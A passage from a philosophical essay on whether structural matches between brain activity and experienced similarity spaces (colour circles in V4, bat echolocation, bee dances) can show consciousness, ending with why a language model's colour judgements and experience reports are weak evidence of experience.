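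Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger (2009) found a difference of this kind in the human visual cortex. They used eight colours of equal brightness and saturation, and reduced the patterns of brain activity to the few dimensions along which they varied most. According to Kob, the colours formed something like the hue circle in an area called V4. Researchers could also identify the colours from activity in V1, an earlier visual area, but there the hues weren't arranged as people experience them.

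Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) use this result to illustrate the rule that a brain area can't be the proper neural correlate of an experience if its activity doesn't preserve the structure of that experience. This rule excludes V1, although V1 processes colour, and leaves V4 as a candidate. Kob sees a practical advantage in this approach because the colours can be bright and clearly visible, so nobody has to decide whether a participant "really" saw a faint flash.

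The number of dimensions a researcher keeps can affect the result, and Kob warns that the brain may not use the dimensions the researcher chooses. Representational similarity analysis avoids this choice. The researcher makes one table of the differences between the brain patterns for each pair of stimuli and another of the differences people report between the same stimuli, then calculates how closely the tables correlate. Kob lists several studies that found evidence of a match, including one on colour in macaques.

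Finding a colour circle in a macaque's brain would be good evidence of how its colour experiences are arranged, if it has any. Whether it would also be evidence that the macaque has colour experiences depends on whether the same pattern can occur unconsciously. Kob contrasts two kinds of theory. On local theories, such as Rafael Malach's, a sensory area produces the relevant pattern only when its processing becomes conscious, perhaps because signals start to flow back and forth within it. The pattern would then be a sign of experience. On other theories, a sensory state becomes conscious only when something further happens, such as the brain broadcasting it widely or representing it in a higher-order state. An unconscious animal could then have the complete pattern. Rosenthal's higher-order theory is of the second kind, so he has little reason to treat a match in V4 as a sign of consciousness.

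Kob says there is little evidence to decide between these views, partly because it's hard to record brain signals for stimuli that people process unconsciously. He leans towards thinking that conscious processing has its own patterns, partly because people with blindsight perform quite differently from other people across a range of perceptual tasks, even if they do well on a single one. This suggests that a complete quality space could be better evidence of consciousness than a single score above chance, because unconscious vision may produce a different quality space. But damage to the visual cortex has effects besides removing awareness, which might explain the unusual results, and nobody knows what quality space an unconscious bat would produce.

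Kob also points out that a pattern found only in conscious processing needn't be what makes the processing conscious. Attention can change the patterns in sensory areas from outside. If broadcasting does the same, a researcher would find a distinctive pattern in V4 whenever someone was conscious of a colour, even though the broadcasting, not the pattern, made the processing conscious.

Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, separates tests that predict which creatures are conscious from tests that predict when they are conscious, what they are conscious of, and how they experience it. He prefers the last kind, which compare the structure of an experience with brain activity, because they set aside some of the difficulties of the others. He notes that a reliable sign of one thing may not be a sign of another. For example, a dark line on a woman's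 belly indicates that she will soon give birth, but not what colour the baby's hair will be. Conversely, a colour circle in an animal's brain may show what the animal's experience of colour would be like without showing that it has any.

A prediction about which animals are conscious is also hard to check. In Fink's account, researchers collect data, propose a general hypothesis and test it on new cases. If the hypothesis is that a certain kind of brain activity is always enough for consciousness, a person who had the activity and reported no experience would count against it. A bat with the same activity couldn't confirm or refute it, because nobody has another way to find out whether the bat is conscious. Failing to find the activity in an octopus would prove even less, because the activity is only supposed to be sufficient for consciousness, and the octopus could be conscious for some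 other reason.

Other brain measures test more directly whether someone is conscious. Smith (2026), in *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, reviews experiments that stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its electrical response. In conscious people, the response is complex and involves interactions between many brain areas. Anaesthesia and sleep reduce this integration. The person doesn't have to do anything, so the method might suit animals. However, Smith limits his conclusions to experiences that adult humans can report, and notes that animal studies lack direct reports. Researchers trust the method in patients who give no reports because its results agreed with what other people reported on waking, or with their lack of reports under anaesthesia. Extending it to mantis shrimps requires a far larger extrapolation from this human evidence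 than the fairly small one needed for monkeys.

### The same pattern in a different place

Paßler and Doerig also object that a matching pattern means little when considered apart from how the rest of the brain uses it. Researchers know the structure of human experience only through behaviour, so a brain pattern meant to explain that structure has to affect what people say or do in a way that preserves it.

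Many patterns in the brain don't meet this condition. For example, neighbouring cells in the early visual cortex often respond to edges at similar angles, so a researcher could map them by angle. But if a surgeon could move one of these cells while keeping all its connections intact, the cell would respond as before and the rest of the brain would be unaffected, so the person couldn't report any difference. Paßler and Doerig conclude that the physical layout of the cells can't give experience its structure.

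They make a similar objection to integrated information theory. Switching off cells that are currently silent would alter the brain's causal organisation, because it would change what *could* happen in the brain, but not what does happen. On their reading of the theory, this should alter the person's experience, but she would still say the same things.

Patterns of activity are better candidates, because later stages of processing can respond to them, but those stages may ignore the structure. Suppose that each colour excites one group of cells in V4 most strongly and groups for similar colours more weakly. The patterns for red and orange would then overlap. If the next stage passed on only the strongest signal, it would treat orange as no more like red than like blue. Paßler and Doerig point out that researchers have proposed such a "winner-takes-all" mechanism for colour. If this mechanism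 exists, the rest of the brain never uses the circle that researchers find in V4 data.

Honeybees provide an example outside the brain. A returning bee does a dance in which fewer wiggles mean the nectar is closer. Similar dances therefore indicate similar distances, and a researcher could arrange all the dances on a line. But Paßler and Doerig, citing the philosopher Nicholas Shea, report that bees don't use the distances along this line, because they respond to each dance separately and don't compare two dances to work out how far apart two patches of flowers are.

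Even a structure that the brain does use can have more than one meaning, because nothing in the structure itself determines what it is for. The colours people see vary from red to green and from yellow to blue. Emotions can also be plotted on two dimensions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Paßler and Doerig imagine two groups of brain cells whose activity has the same two-dimensional structure, one used for colour and the other for emotion. If someone could swap the groups and connect each one correctly in its new place, each would serve the other's function.

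This is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to find a familiar pattern in a bat's brain. A ring of activity might represent the texture of echoes, the direction of flight or something no researcher has thought of. A researcher would have to find out which stimuli produce the activity and how it affects the bat's behavior. She could, for example, disturb the activity slightly so that the patterns for some echoes became more similar, and see whether the bat began to confuse those echoes. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the bat uses the structure. But it would again be evidence about which echoes the bat can tell apart, and unconscious perception could explain it.

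Kob is less worried about how the brain reads its own patterns. He thinks that two similar patterns show that the brain is processing two stimuli in similar ways, and that similar processing tends to have similar effects, whether or not any later stage reads the whole map. He reports that the similarity of brain patterns predicted people's reaction times in the picture searches described earlier, and that differences between people's brain patterns went with differences in their behaviour. These findings are evidence against the suspicion that the patterns are accidental, but they don't resolve the objection about colour and emotion, since a pattern could be useful in both places.

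Malach also cites a comparison between human brains and artificial neural networks trained on pictures of faces. The networks arranged the faces in much the same way as brain areas that respond to faces. In his analogy, an alien who knows nothing about flight notices that both flies and aeroplanes have wings, and could reasonably conclude that wings matter for flying. By the same reasoning, the arrangement of faces probably matters for recognising them. But unless these networks are conscious, which few people believe, the similarity also shows that a system can arrange faces this way without experiencing them.

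### Similarity judgements learned from text

A language model, a computer program trained to continue text, could produce a colour map without processing any pictures. With enough training text, it might answer that orange is more like red than like green, like the colour-blind people who produced the hue circle from names alone. If an experimenter asked it about every triad of colour names and applied multidimensional scaling to its answers, she might well get a hue circle. She couldn't begin Rosenthal's procedure, however, because a program that receives only text cannot be shown lights to tell apart.

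The program's answers would be good evidence of how people write about colour, but very weak evidence that colours look like anything to the program, because it could have learned each answer from people who can see. A human participant could also answer some of the questions from memory, without comparing any experiences, which is a reason to show people coloured chips instead of a list of names.

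Rosenthal trusts people's sincere reports of how things seem, but such reports have the same weakness when they come from a program. A sentence such as "red looks warm to me" occurs so often in human writing that a program could produce it whether or not anything looked warm to it. Bats have no access to human descriptions of sonar, so if a bat's choices among echoes turned out to have a detailed structure, that structure must have come from the bat's own dealings with echoes, although the bat might still have acquired it without feeling anything.
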